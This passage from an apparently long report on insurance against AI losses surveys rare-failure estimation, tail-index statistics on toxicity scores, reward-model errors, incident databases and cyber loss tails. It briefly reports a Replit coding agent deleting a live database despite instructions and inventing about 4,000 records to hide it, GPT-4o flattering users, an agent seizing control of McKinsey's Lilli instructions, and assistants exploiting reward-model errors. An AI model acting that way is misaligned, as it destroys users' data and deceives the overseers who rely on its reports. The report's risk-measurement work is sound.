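Here k is the number of replies, h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, and p and q are the reply's probabilities under the original and unsafe versions. Suppose 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate is then 250/(500 × 5,000), or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the original would probably have included no harmful ones.

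The method fails when the unsafe version misbehaves differently from the original. If half of the original's harmful replies take a form that the unsafe version almost never produces, 500 samples will probably include none of them. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. Occasionally the sample will include one such reply, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

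Three later methods deal with different parts of this problem:

- **Finding the failure without examples.** Building an unsafe version usually requires examples of the failure, which are hard to get if it is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjust the model's weights towards the failure using a score that rises as a reply gets closer to it. They estimated events as rare as one in a billion, but only in small models and for events simple enough to check, such as whether a given word fragment appears. In their tests, the method of Dorman and colleagues, which searches by altering replies piece by piece, found no cases of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.
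- **Reversing the safety training.** Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training and push it in the opposite direction until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there, along with how fast it changes, and extend a straight line back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct counting. For short pieces of code that could fail in only one way, reweighting was more accurate than the line. For longer code with several possible faults, reweighting sometimes missed badly.
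- **Working from replies alone.** Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt instead of the reply. They keep the worst share of a batch of prompts, say a tenth, generate variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. After three rounds, the surviving prompts represent the worst thousandth. They used this to find prompts that draw extremely long replies, including from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

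| Method | Access needed | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights and an automatic judge of harm | 10 to 20 times fewer replies, for rates near 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's weights and a score that can guide training | Over 800 times less computing, for rates below 1 in 10 million |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | The model's word probabilities before and after safety training | About 1,000 labelled replies in place of hundreds of thousands, for rates near 1 in 100,000 |
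| Eshra and colleagues | Replies only | As few as 200 queries |

An insurer could use only the last of these on a leading closed model without the developer's help. But Eshra and colleagues build their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of word fragments, so the prompts don't resemble what people write. They warn that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

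The other three methods give a rate for particular prompts, and that rate can change greatly with the wording, so even an exact figure for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

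Sampling and extrapolation work better together. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence because measuring harmful replies in general took too much computation, which importance sampling reduces. Angell and colleagues tried something similar, and predicted the worst of 70% of their rephrased requests well from the other 30%. This was an easy test, because the split was random and rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides. They also studied only single replies from models that do not reason step by step. An agent that takes hundreds of actions has many more ways to fail, and the weights in importance sampling become less stable as the output gets longer.

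### From bad replies to losses

All of these methods estimate the chance of a bad reply. This gives an insurer only partial information about frequency, which also depends on how people use the model. In the worked example, the worst of a million prompts has a 1 in 340 chance of drawing a harmful reply. A person who sends it once will probably get a harmless reply, but an attacker who sends it 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. A failure can also be likely without any unusually risky prompt: if a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, sending each of them once has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

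None of the methods estimates how much damage a failure causes. A judge that marks replies as harmful or harmless gives the same mark to a leaked password for an empty test account and one for a bank's payment system. Reply length is a partial exception, since long replies cost the provider money, but a provider can limit this cost by capping length.

A company that knew exactly how many passwords its chatbot would leak next year would still need the tail index of the costs to estimate the largest loss.

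## Testing toxicity scores for a fat tail

To estimate a tail index, a researcher needs a severity for each bad output, not just a label of harmful or harmless. Researchers rarely know how much harm an output caused, so some use scores from an automatic classifier instead. Zhou used toxicity scores to test whether language models differ in the shape of their tails. Zhou found no reliable difference, but the analysis produced three results that a less careful analyst could have published as discoveries.

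### Rules fixed in advance

Zhou tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model continued the same 30,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test of offensive output. Detoxify, a classifier, then scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic.

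The question was whether two models could have the same average score, and the same average over their worst tenth, but different tail indices. If so, the usual safety statistics would miss something. Before the full run, Zhou decided that a difference would count only if it met all of these conditions:

- The two models had nearly equal means and nearly equal averages over their worst tenth.
- Each model had at least 500 exceedances.
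- A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the generalized Pareto formula for either model.
- Neither estimate changed by 0.05 or more when the threshold moved two percentile points up or down.
- The estimates differed by more than 0.10, and their 95% intervals did not overlap.

### The standard error of a tail index

The standard error of an estimated tail index ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of exceedances. Zhou takes this formula from Smith's *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions* (1987). It applies to maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, when ξ is above −1/2 and there are many independent exceedances.

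For example, an index of 0.3 estimated from 370 exceedances, about as many as there are claims in the Secura record, has a standard error of 0.07. The 95% range runs from 0.17 to 0.43, so a few hundred exceedances can be enough to show that the tail is fat and the variance is finite.

Comparing two models takes more data because both estimates are uncertain. The calculation has three steps:

1. With n exceedances from each model, the standard error of the difference is (1 + ξ)√(2/n).
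2. At the usual 5% level, a test detects a difference when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of this, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all.
3. Setting Δ equal to 2.80(1 + ξ)√(2/n) and solving for n gives n = 15.7(1 + ξ)²/Δ².

| Difference to detect | Exceedances per model, ξ near 0 | Exceedances per model, ξ near 0.65 |
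|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 1,070 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 4,270 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 17,100 |

Halving the difference quadruples the data needed, and fatter tails require more data than thinner ones. Zhou planned to use the top 5% of scores, so 30,000 prompts would give 1,500 exceedances per model, slightly short of the 1,570 needed.

The study's rules are also stricter than the test in this calculation. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances per model, a true difference of 0.15 passed the last rule 90% of the time. A true difference of 0.10 passed less than half the time, regardless of the number of exceedances, because about half the estimates fell below the 0.10 minimum.

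### A difference that disappeared

Zhou began with a pilot of 2,000 prompts, which gave only 100 exceedances per condition. The pilot compared Qwen in its normal state with versions that had random noise added to their inputs. The estimated index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, a difference of 0.28. The goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. In the full run, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

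The standard error formula would have shown that the gap of 0.28 could easily be due to chance. With 100 exceedances on each side, the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. This gap was also the largest of the six between the pilot's four noise levels. The goodness-of-fit test could not reveal the problem because it checks only whether some generalized Pareto curve fits the data, and many quite different curves fit 100 points.

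### An infinite mean for a score below 1

In the full run, the four models had estimated indices between 0.91 and 1.21 on the raw scores. An index above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. This time the goodness-of-fit test rejected the formula for three of the four models. The estimates also depended heavily on the threshold. Mistral-Nemo's estimated index was 1.21 using the top 5% of its scores but −1.01 using the top 1%.

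Most of the scores were tiny. In the pilot, Qwen's averaged 0.003, and its worst tenth averaged 0.02. Scores above a low threshold can therefore be many times larger than the threshold before they approach the maximum of 1, and over that range their distribution can look like a power law. Above a high threshold, the maximum matters more. Among the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's scores, 14% were above 0.9.

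Zhou removed the ceiling with a logit transform, which replaces each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)). A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. For the top 1% of the transformed scores, the generalized Pareto formula fitted all four models, and the estimated indices ranged from about −0.18 to 0, so the tails were thin on this scale.

That result is based on about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the study's minimum of 500, and Zhou chose the top 1% after seeing the data. The standard error of about 0.06 is easily small enough to rule out an index of 0.9, but too large to rule out a slightly fat tail.

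### One threshold out of five

After the transform, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. One of the 30 comparisons met every condition except stability. At the threshold for the top 3% of scores, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. An analyst who looked only at that threshold could have reported that the two models' tails differed in shape.

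Moving the threshold by two percentile points changed Qwen's estimate by more than 0.05, so the comparison failed. Over a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17, which is larger than the supposed difference.

The stability rule is strict, though. The standard error formula implies that two models with perfectly regular thin tails would fail it by chance about half the time at this threshold. If two models fail the rule, the difference between them is unreliable, but their tails may still have different shapes.

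For the top 1% of scores, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were the only pair with sufficiently similar means and worst tenths. Their indices differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. With 300 exceedances each, even a standard test would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about a quarter of the time. Zhou therefore concludes only that the study detected no difference of 0.10 or more in this pair, without claiming that no difference exists.

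Zhou also tried a severity score with no ceiling, based on how improbable each continuation was according to another language model. The generalized Pareto formula did not fit the scores for any of the four models at any threshold tested. The highest scores included stray computer code and website boilerplate, so the tail mixed several kinds of text and no single curve described it. The rules have confirmed a genuine difference in simulations but not yet in real data.

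### Errors in reward models

The tail of a score matters more directly when developers train a model to increase that score. In post-training, they often build a reward model that predicts how highly people would rate a reply, then train an assistant to earn high rewards. Reward models make mistakes, so the assistant may learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates. Developers usually guard against this by penalising the KL divergence, which measures how far the assistant's behaviour has moved from the original model's.

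Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this safeguard can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, in the broad sense that includes lognormal distributions. An assistant could then get an arbitrarily high average reward, with almost no penalty, while being no more useful than before.

Suppose training raises the chance of a reply with a reward above 1,000 to one in a thousand. This adds at least 1 to the average reward. If rewards originally followed a power law with exponent 2, such replies had a one-in-a-million chance, and the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.006. If rewards were exponential with a mean of 1, such replies were almost impossible, and the divergence is about 0.99. As training targets rarer and larger rewards for the same gain in the average, the divergence approaches zero under the power law but not under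 the exponential.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. On text written by a language model, the rewards were roughly normal, so the tail was thin. On random strings, one reward model gave an ambiguous result. These tests measured the tails of the rewards, not the errors, because measuring the errors requires knowing how good each reply really is. Thin-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are thin-tailed too.

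Later measurements have not found a clear fat tail in raw rewards either. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) found that the upper tail of a newer reward model's scores looked like that of a normal distribution in a handful of examples. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reported tails from light to heavy, depending on the prompt, but it squeezed the rewards into a range from 0 to 1 and called a tail "heavy" when many replies scored close to the maximum. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) created heavy-tailed rewards artificially for its experiments by stretching the scale without changing the order of the replies.

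Thin-tailed errors can still do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the harm also depends on how that gap is related to the goal, for instance whether the worst replies are the most overrated.

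A common way of using reward models shows why. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found that correct answers earned higher rewards on average, but incorrect ones often varied more. If both groups follow normal curves, the more variable group eventually supplies the highest reward. The crossover comes at roughly

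N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers average one point more and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, wrong answers start to win after about 260 attempts.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that any rescaling that preserves this order leaves the chosen answer unchanged. It can also turn a thin tail into a fat one, so the shape of the reward tail cannot by itself determine whether the method works. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model. In six of them, all involving computer code, the answers with the highest rewards were correct less often than average. Finding these cases required checking the answers. The spread of the top rewards did not help predict where generating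 fewer answers would improve the results.

### Tail shape depends on the scale

Earthquakes are an example of how the scale of measurement affects the tail. Earthquakes one magnitude higher are about ten times rarer but release about 32 times as much energy. Over the range where this pattern holds, the same earthquakes have a tail index of 0 when measured by magnitude and about 1.5 when measured by energy.

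*Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (2010) explains that a linear change of scale, such as converting dollars to euros, does not affect the type of tail, but a nonlinear change, such as taking logarithms, can alter it and lead to quite different forecasts of future extremes. The logit transform is nonlinear, so the finding that the tails are thin applies to the logits of toxicity scores, not to toxicity in general.

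An insurer would need to convert those logits into losses, and the tail of the losses would depend on the conversion. Suppose the amounts by which logits exceed some threshold follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If the loss rises in proportion to the logit, its tail is thin. If each additional unit doubles the loss, the losses have an index of 0.69 and infinite variance. If it triples the loss, the index is 1.10 and the mean is infinite too. Toxicity scores contain no information about losses, so we cannot use them to determine which conversion is right.

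There may be no sensible conversion from score to harm, because Detoxify estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how much harm it does. Zhou quotes three continuations from Mistral-Nemo that scored above 0.995 and within 0.003 of one another: a fictional threat of murder, a football fan's rant and a quarrel between passengers and a driver.

Choosing a convenient scale can also hide the losses that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades shares, where profits and losses are heavy-tailed. Its developers could limit its rewards to a fixed range, which would prevent the failure in the paper's proof. But the system would then be penalised little more for a ruinous loss than for a large one, and the money lost could still have a fat tail even though the rewards would not.

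## Public records of AI incidents: what they say about severity

Incident databases list harms that people noticed, whereas a toxicity score describes a piece of text whether or not it hurt anyone. The databases are therefore the obvious place to look for the tail of AI losses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, had numbered its incidents up to 1697 by September 2026. The losses are mostly not recorded in dollars and mostly do not come from comparable failures; otherwise, there would be plenty of them for estimating a tail index.

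### How an incident gets its grade

Experts and members of the public submit incidents, usually based on news stories. Trout and colleagues treat the total as a minimum because the record omits incidents that no journalist covered and nobody submitted.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds the severity ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, which sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. The first time, the model summarised the news reports, listed the harms and classified the type of risk. The second time, it rated the severity of each harm from 1 to 5, using only the list of harms because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings. The original version had ten categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. The current version has 13, according to MIT, and its preset filters label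 anything rated 4 or above "severe or catastrophic".

In spot checks, Mylius found that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. MIT now reports that the model's ratings match the expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other.

A model that grades severity with a small error rate is good enough for describing typical incidents, but its errors matter more when counting rare, severe ones. Suppose 25 of 1,700 incidents are severe. If the model recognises all 25 but also grades 2% of the others as severe, it will report about 58 severe incidents, more than half of them wrongly. Somebody could reread those 58 in a few days to find the mistakes.

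The tracker also sorts incidents by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. It puts 5% in the prohibited class and 26% in the high-risk class. Those levels depend mainly on what a system is for, so they don't measure how much harm it did.

### Deepfakes and copyright suits

Many of the incidents are not system failures. MIT classes about half as intentional, and the largest group involves malicious users, mostly committing fraud or running scams. Systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of all reports. Incident 1697 concerns a police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. A perfectly reliable system would not have prevented this misuse.

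*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by the RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, examines the subset of incidents involving generative AI. Of its 713 incidents, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. It also examines 249 lawsuits over generative AI, of which 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. The incidents and lawsuits therefore largely concern different things, and neither group is mainly about AI systems making mistakes. Companies that merely use AI, which would be the typical customers for AI insurance, barely appear in the data, according to Sellers (2026) in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

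Court opinions show a similar mismatch. In *Visible to the Court* (2026), intellectual property accounts for 29% of US federal court opinions about AI, while the closest incident category accounts for 0.2% of incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of incidents but have no clear counterpart among the court categories.

The choice of categories also greatly affects the percentages. *Visible to the Court* puts only 8.5% of incidents under "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", while RAND puts 84% under misinformation and deepfakes. RAND looked only at generative AI, which explains part of the gap. But a fake video of a celebrity selling a bogus investment can count as misinformation in one scheme and fraud in another, so anyone quoting these percentages should also give the category definitions.

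The largest sum of money connected with these records comes from a copyright case, which Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The dispute was over pirated books in the training data, not anything a model did. If 248 other lawsuits cost $1 million each, this settlement would make up 86% of the combined total. A curve fitted to all 249 amounts would have a very fat tail that mainly reflected copyright law.

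### What 25 severe incidents could show

Suppose a researcher removes deepfakes and copyright suits from the public records and finds 25 severe failures, each with a known loss above $1 million. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to those losses gives an estimated tail index ξ of 0.5. How much can the researcher conclude about the tail from 25 losses?

The standard error is 1.5/√25, or 0.3, by the formula that Zhou used for toxicity scores. The 95% interval is 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.3, or about −0.09 to 1.09. Losses have a hard upper limit at the bottom of that range and an infinite mean at the top.

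To see what this means in money, take the loss that only one severe incident in 1,000 would exceed. Solving the generalized Pareto formula for the excess over the threshold gives

y = (σ/ξ) · (1000^ξ − 1)

where σ is the scale. The table holds σ fixed at $1 million.

| Tail index ξ | Excess that one severe incident in 1,000 goes beyond | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | $5 million | $0.9 million |
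| 0.5 | $61 million | $2 million |
| 1.09 | $1,700 million | infinite |

An insurer could easily cover the first of these risks. The third would have no finite fair price without a policy limit.

The researcher would also have to estimate the scale, σ, which narrows the range a little because a fatter fitted tail usually comes with a smaller σ. The high and low estimates of the one-in-1,000 loss still differ by a factor of about 200.

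The 25 incidents might be enough to suggest that the tail is fat. If the true index were 0, the standard error would be only 0.2, so an estimate of 0.5 would be 2.5 standard errors above 0, though the formula is rough for so small a sample. But 25 incidents are far too few to show how fat the tail is, since estimating an index of 0.5 to within 0.1 would take about 860 severe incidents.

### Why the real record is worse

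The example assumes that losses are measured in dollars and come from one kind of system, that there is no bias in which losses the researcher hears about, and that no lawsuits are still open. The public record meets none of these assumptions.

Severity grades rank incidents but don't measure the size of the loss, so counts of grades alone can't show how fat the tail is. Suppose 100 incidents have a grade of at least 4, and ten of those have a grade of 5. If losses follow a power law, these counts imply a tail index of 1 if grade 5 starts at ten times the loss needed for grade 4, about 2.1 if it starts at three times that loss, and 0.5 if it starts at 100 times. Grade 5 also has no upper limit, so a $100 million loss and a $100 billion loss could get the same grade. Mylius adds that the grades are not meant to be equivalent across categories, so a 4 for privacy need not be as bad as a 4 for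 physical harm.

Large losses are more likely to make the news than small ones. If the true index is 0.5 and the chance of a story rises with the square root of the loss, the losses in the news will have an index of about 0.67. This bias would disappear above the size at which every loss gets reported, but it isn't clear that AI losses have such a size. Companies settle many cases privately. Trout and colleagues also point out that an AI agent can keep producing plausible but wrong work without any visible fault, so the company may not know it has suffered a loss.

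A deepfake generator, a licence-plate reader and a coding agent have little in common as sources of loss. Pooling their incidents from public records can create a fat tail that none of the systems has on its own. If each system's losses are exponential but the average loss varies enough between systems, the combined losses can follow an exact power law. An insurer that used the pooled data to cover one coding agent would then badly overestimate the agent's tail risk.

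A lawsuit may take years to produce a dollar figure, and the most serious cases tend to take longest. Some of the worst incidents on record therefore have no figure yet. Trout and colleagues suggest that the current wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Unsettled claims made the tail index hard to estimate even in motor insurance.

The worst AI disasters may not have happened yet. Trout and colleagues use $50 billion as a rough threshold for losses that private insurers could hardly cover. Public chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without causing such a loss. By the rule of three, four years without one rule out only constant rates above 0.75 a year at 95% confidence, which is almost no reassurance. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants the US government to require insurers to price the most severe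 AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. These prices would be based on scenarios and judgement instead of a record of losses.

Better records would solve some of these problems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that lists the type of system, estimated loss and cause for each incident, and combines their private claims with public reports. This would replace severity grades with monetary losses and let analysts separate incidents involving coding agents from those involving deepfakes. Losses decided in court would still take as long to appear, and analysts would still need a measure of exposure.

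### Dividing incidents by use

Nobody has a figure for total AI use comparable to the policy-years that motor insurers record or the mileage that Waymo records. Trout and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing growth rates. They estimated whether incidents were growing faster or more slowly than use, but not how many incidents occur per million uses.

Their incident index averages four series, each measured relative to its 2023 level where the data allow:

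- incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits over such systems (173 from 2023 to 2025)
- OpenAI's figures on complaints, content moderation and reports to NCMEC, the US centre for missing and exploited children
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports to NCMEC

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double.

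From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 4-fold (2 × 2) and the usage index about 20-fold (4.5 × 4.5), so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues report that this result held in their sensitivity tests, including those that left out one or two series at a time.

Even so, the number is fragile, because the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how hard each company looks for abuse. If a company doubles its moderation effort, it may ban twice as many accounts even if users' behaviour hasn't changed. One bulk removal of shared links accounted for over 80% of OpenAI's proactive actions in 2024. Trout and colleagues sensibly excluded it, but a single policy change could have dominated the series. Anthropic's data also have no usable starting point, since the 2023 figure for bans is missing and the one for NCMEC reports is zero.

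The usage index has the opposite weakness, because the fastest-growing series dominates a simple average of growth multiples. If four series grow 5-fold and a fifth grows 50-fold, the average grows 14-fold. The fastest-growing series may well be the amount of text processed, since newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. One question may now produce many times as much text as in 2023 without creating many times as many chances of harm.

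Still, use grew so much faster than incidents that a real decline in incidents per use seems more likely than not. Trout and colleagues attribute the decline partly to better models and partly to people learning where the models work reliably. The total number of incidents still rose, which matters to an insurer whose premiums don't grow with its customers' use of AI. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest basing premiums on use.

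The ratio also leaves out severity. In the series of lawsuits, a suit over a death counts the same as one over a refund. If incidents per use fall by 80% while the average loss per incident rises more than 5-fold, the loss per use still rises.

### Whether the worst losses are growing

Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing. Their main evidence is the sequence from the Air Canada refund to the Wolf River and wrongful-death suits. They also cite 2026 lawsuits that accuse AI systems of practising law without a licence.

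The growing number of incidents explains some of the increase. If losses follow a power law, quadrupling the number of incidents multiplies the typical largest loss by 4^ξ, which is 2 when ξ is 0.5 and 4 when ξ is 1. The jump from one passenger's discount to tens of millions of dollars is far larger. But these are prominent examples, and nobody has shown that they were the largest losses of their years. Wolf River's figure is also the loss the company claims, not an amount awarded by a court.

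The sequence begins with a trivial case partly because it covers only chatbots and the systems that followed them. Deadly AI failures date back to at least 2018, when the fatal Uber crash happened.

A better argument for growing severity is that newer systems can do more. The Air Canada chatbot could only give a customer false information. In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user told it not to make any changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. The possible loss from such an agent depends on what the database is used for, and companies are connecting agents to more valuable systems each year. This is a good reason to expect larger losses, but it doesn't help estimate the tail index.

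According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, some in the industry think the warnings from Trout and colleagues may be overstated, and note that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has a commercial interest in specialist AI cover. That interest is a reason to want independent data on severity, but less of a reason to distrust the usage index, because the index makes AI look safer.

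### How quickly incidents go out of date

If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. A system involved in an incident two years ago could then work alone for only a small fraction of the time that current systems can. It may have made more mistakes, but its mistakes had less opportunity to cause a large loss.

The mix of incidents has also changed. From 2021 to 2025, the share that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share that people caused on purpose rose every year. An analyst who pooled those five years would overestimate the share of today's incidents that come from a lack of capability or robustness and underestimate the share that are deliberate.

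Some AI faults are fixed soon after they cause harm. In 2025, OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, found that it was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions, and reversed the change about a week later. Harm from that week belongs in the record, but the version that caused it is no longer in use. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI agents go through a full cycle of development, use and improvement in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. Fast repair gives a hidden flaw less time to do damage, but it also makes incident data go out of date sooner.

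Growth in the number of incidents partly offsets this. If incidents double every year, about half of all those on record happened in the past 12 months. But keeping only that half of the 25 severe incidents would leave 12 or 13. With an estimated index of 0.5, the 95% interval would widen to about −0.33 to 1.33. Keeping all 25 gives a narrower interval, but the estimated index may no longer apply.

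A compromise is to keep the old incidents but adjust their losses, as motor insurers do when they correct old claims for inflation. This works if losses have all grown by roughly the same factor, because multiplying every loss by a constant leaves the tail index unchanged. It fails if the new systems cause different kinds of loss. For example, an analyst can't estimate the loss from a deleted database by scaling up the loss from a chatbot's bad advice on refunds.

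### What near misses could add

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes near misses in its definition of an incident, which covers events that "did or could have caused harm". Near misses are usually much more common than disasters, and people can report them immediately instead of waiting for a court award.

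Near misses are most useful for estimating the frequency of disasters. The yearly rate of disasters is the yearly rate of near misses multiplied by the ratio of disasters to near misses. If agents come close to deleting an important database 200 times a year, and there is one disaster for every 1,000 near misses, a disaster should occur about once every five years. Two hundred events are enough to estimate the rate of near misses to within about 14%, but the ratio is much harder to estimate. If it could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the expected gap between disasters could be from six months to 50 years.

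Incident reports would help narrow that range if they recorded which safeguards failed, which one finally worked, and what the agent had access to at the time. Trout and colleagues describe an agent that exploited a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey with over 40,000 users. Within two hours it could read and change the database, including the instructions that governed Lilli's behaviour. A report of the loss alone would omit most of what matters about that event, which is how much damage someone with the same access could have done. Recording near misses would also document more kinds of failure, which would improve a Good-Turing estimate of how many future failures will be of a new kind.

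A near miss is weaker evidence about severity than an actual loss because someone has to estimate what the loss would have been. An expert who had seen only the less severe of the two British railway accidents could reasonably have predicted a much worse one, but would have had to guess how likely it was and how many people would die.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected voluntary incident reports for decades, and it protects the identity of the people who report. Trout and colleagues want a similar anonymous system for AI at NIST, the US standards institute. They think reports of AI incidents should be easier to share than reports of cyber attacks, because publishing how often a model invents facts doesn't help an attacker or reveal anyone's personal data.

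Trout and colleagues doubt, however, that volunteers will be enough. A developer has little reason to publicise a near miss that could hurt its reputation, and insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits. They therefore want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires some companies to report serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators, so the insurers who need it to set prices may never see it.

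## Cyber losses: a fat-tailed risk with two decades of claims

Cyber insurance covers the costs of hacking, data theft and computer failures. Researchers have fitted tails to these losses since at least 2008, so cyber risk gives some idea of how much a longer record would help with AI. Large cyber losses are almost certainly far more common than they would be under a thin-tailed distribution. But researchers still disagree about whether the average loss is finite, which determines whether an insurer gains anything by pooling many policies.

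Most of these studies report the exponent α = 1/ξ. A smaller α means a fatter tail, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or below. The motor estimates of ξ, from 0.29 to about 0.65, correspond to values of α from about 3.4 down to 1.5.

### Counting stolen records

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. They measured each loss by the number of records exposed, such as card numbers or medical files. Above a threshold of about 70,000 records, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1.

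The distribution of incident sizes stayed the same even though incidents became much more frequent until mid-2006, and it was similar for businesses, schools, governments and medical organisations. With an exponent of 0.7, twice as many incidents typically expose about 2.7 times as many records, because a longer list is more likely to include an enormous incident. The internet would therefore seem to get more dangerous even if hackers became no more active or skilful.

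Later data suggest that the tail did change. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) examined 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records between 2005 and 2017. The exponent for attacks by outsiders fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. One breach in ten is more than 35 times the threshold at an exponent of 0.65, and more than 700 times the threshold at 0.35. Accidental disclosures, lost devices and thefts by insiders showed no clear trend.

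A plain power law fitted the recent hacks worse than either a power law with a ceiling or a lognormal curve, and the data were not enough to show which of those two fitted better. Both have finite means, but hacks can still be very large when the ceiling is billions of records. For the second half of 2018, Wheatley and colleagues forecast a median of 0.5 billion hacked records in the US, with about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion, which would have roughly doubled the total since 2005.

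### From records to dollars

What an insurer pays depends on the cost of a breach, which rises more slowly than the number of records. Wheatley and colleagues cite one study in which cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, and another, which included larger breaches, in which the power is only 0.3. Dividing the tail exponent for records by this power gives the tail exponent for cost. If the exponent for records is 0.7, the exponent for cost is 0.92 using the first study, which implies an infinite mean, and 2.3 using the second, which implies a finite mean and variance.

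Some researchers avoid the conversion by using recorded costs. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, Eling and Wirfs (2019) took cyber losses from a database of operational losses and used extreme value theory to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. Wheatley and colleagues put the mean of these losses at $43 million and the median at $1.5 million. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) give the exponent as 0.6–0.7, the same range as for nuclear power accidents.

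Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, obtained somewhat higher figures from two commercial databases, Advisen and SAS.

| Database and cause | Losses above the threshold | Exponent | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
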